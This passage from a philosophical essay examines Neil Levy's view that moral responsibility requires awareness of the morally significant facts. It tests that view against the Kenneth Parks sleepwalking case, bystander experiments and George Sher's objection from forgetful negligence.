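Whether a person can explain a classification may also seem to affect whether we can blame her for it. Neil Levy, in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), argues that people are responsible for an act only if they are aware of the facts that give it its moral significance. For Levy, people count as aware of a fact, even without attending to it, if the information guides what they do and they could easily bring it to mind. A driver who stops at a red light while talking is therefore aware of the light.

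Levy's reason is that information of this kind can interact with everything else a person believes and cares about. He thinks that if it can't, the person's act doesn't express their values as a whole. He discusses Kenneth Parks, a Canadian who drove to his parents-in-law's house in 1987 and killed his mother-in-law, apparently while sleepwalking. Parks's affection for her couldn't influence what he was doing, and a jury acquitted him.

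Levy's condition concerns the facts of the situation, whereas most of the experiments on self-explanation concern what caused the judgement. In all their experiments on emergencies, Latané and Darley asked the participants whether the presence of other people had affected them. According to Nisbett and Wilson, the participants always denied it. But most of those who heard the seizure over the intercom knew that somebody was in trouble. Those who stayed in their seats were wrong about why they did so, but on Levy's view they could still be to blame for staying.

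The boy's accent is a harder case. If it changed the attendant's decision without her knowledge, she was unaware of the fact that made the decision unfair. Levy would say that she isn't responsible for the discrimination, though she may be responsible for something else, such as ignoring a warning that she had been treating some visitors differently.

Many philosophers think that this excuses too many people. In *Who Knew?* (2009), George Sher describes a woman who leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. She means to be gone for a moment, but a problem at the school distracts her, and by the time she remembers the dog, it has collapsed. While she was inside, it didn't occur to her that the dog was in danger. Most people would still blame her, and Sher thinks they are right to.

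Levy can reply that we should look for an earlier moment when she was aware of the risk. If she knew that school visits tend to drag on and took the chance anyway, we can blame her for that. Similarly, we can blame an attendant who misses a motorcycle because she is looking at her phone, as long as she knew that looking at it would make her miss things.

There isn't always such a moment. The driver who turned in at the park gate looking for a short cut may never have decided to ignore the signs. On Levy's view, it is hard to see what we could blame her for. Yet it seems natural to say that she should have paid more attention, and that someone who cared more about the people in the park would have. Similarly, if the man who grew up in a household where nobody minded whether the servants were in pain doesn't notice their pain because it has never mattered to him, his failure to notice seems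 less an excuse than part of what is wrong with him. Levy could answer that he didn't choose his upbringing. That is true, but he didn't choose his kinder habits either, and people give him credit for those.
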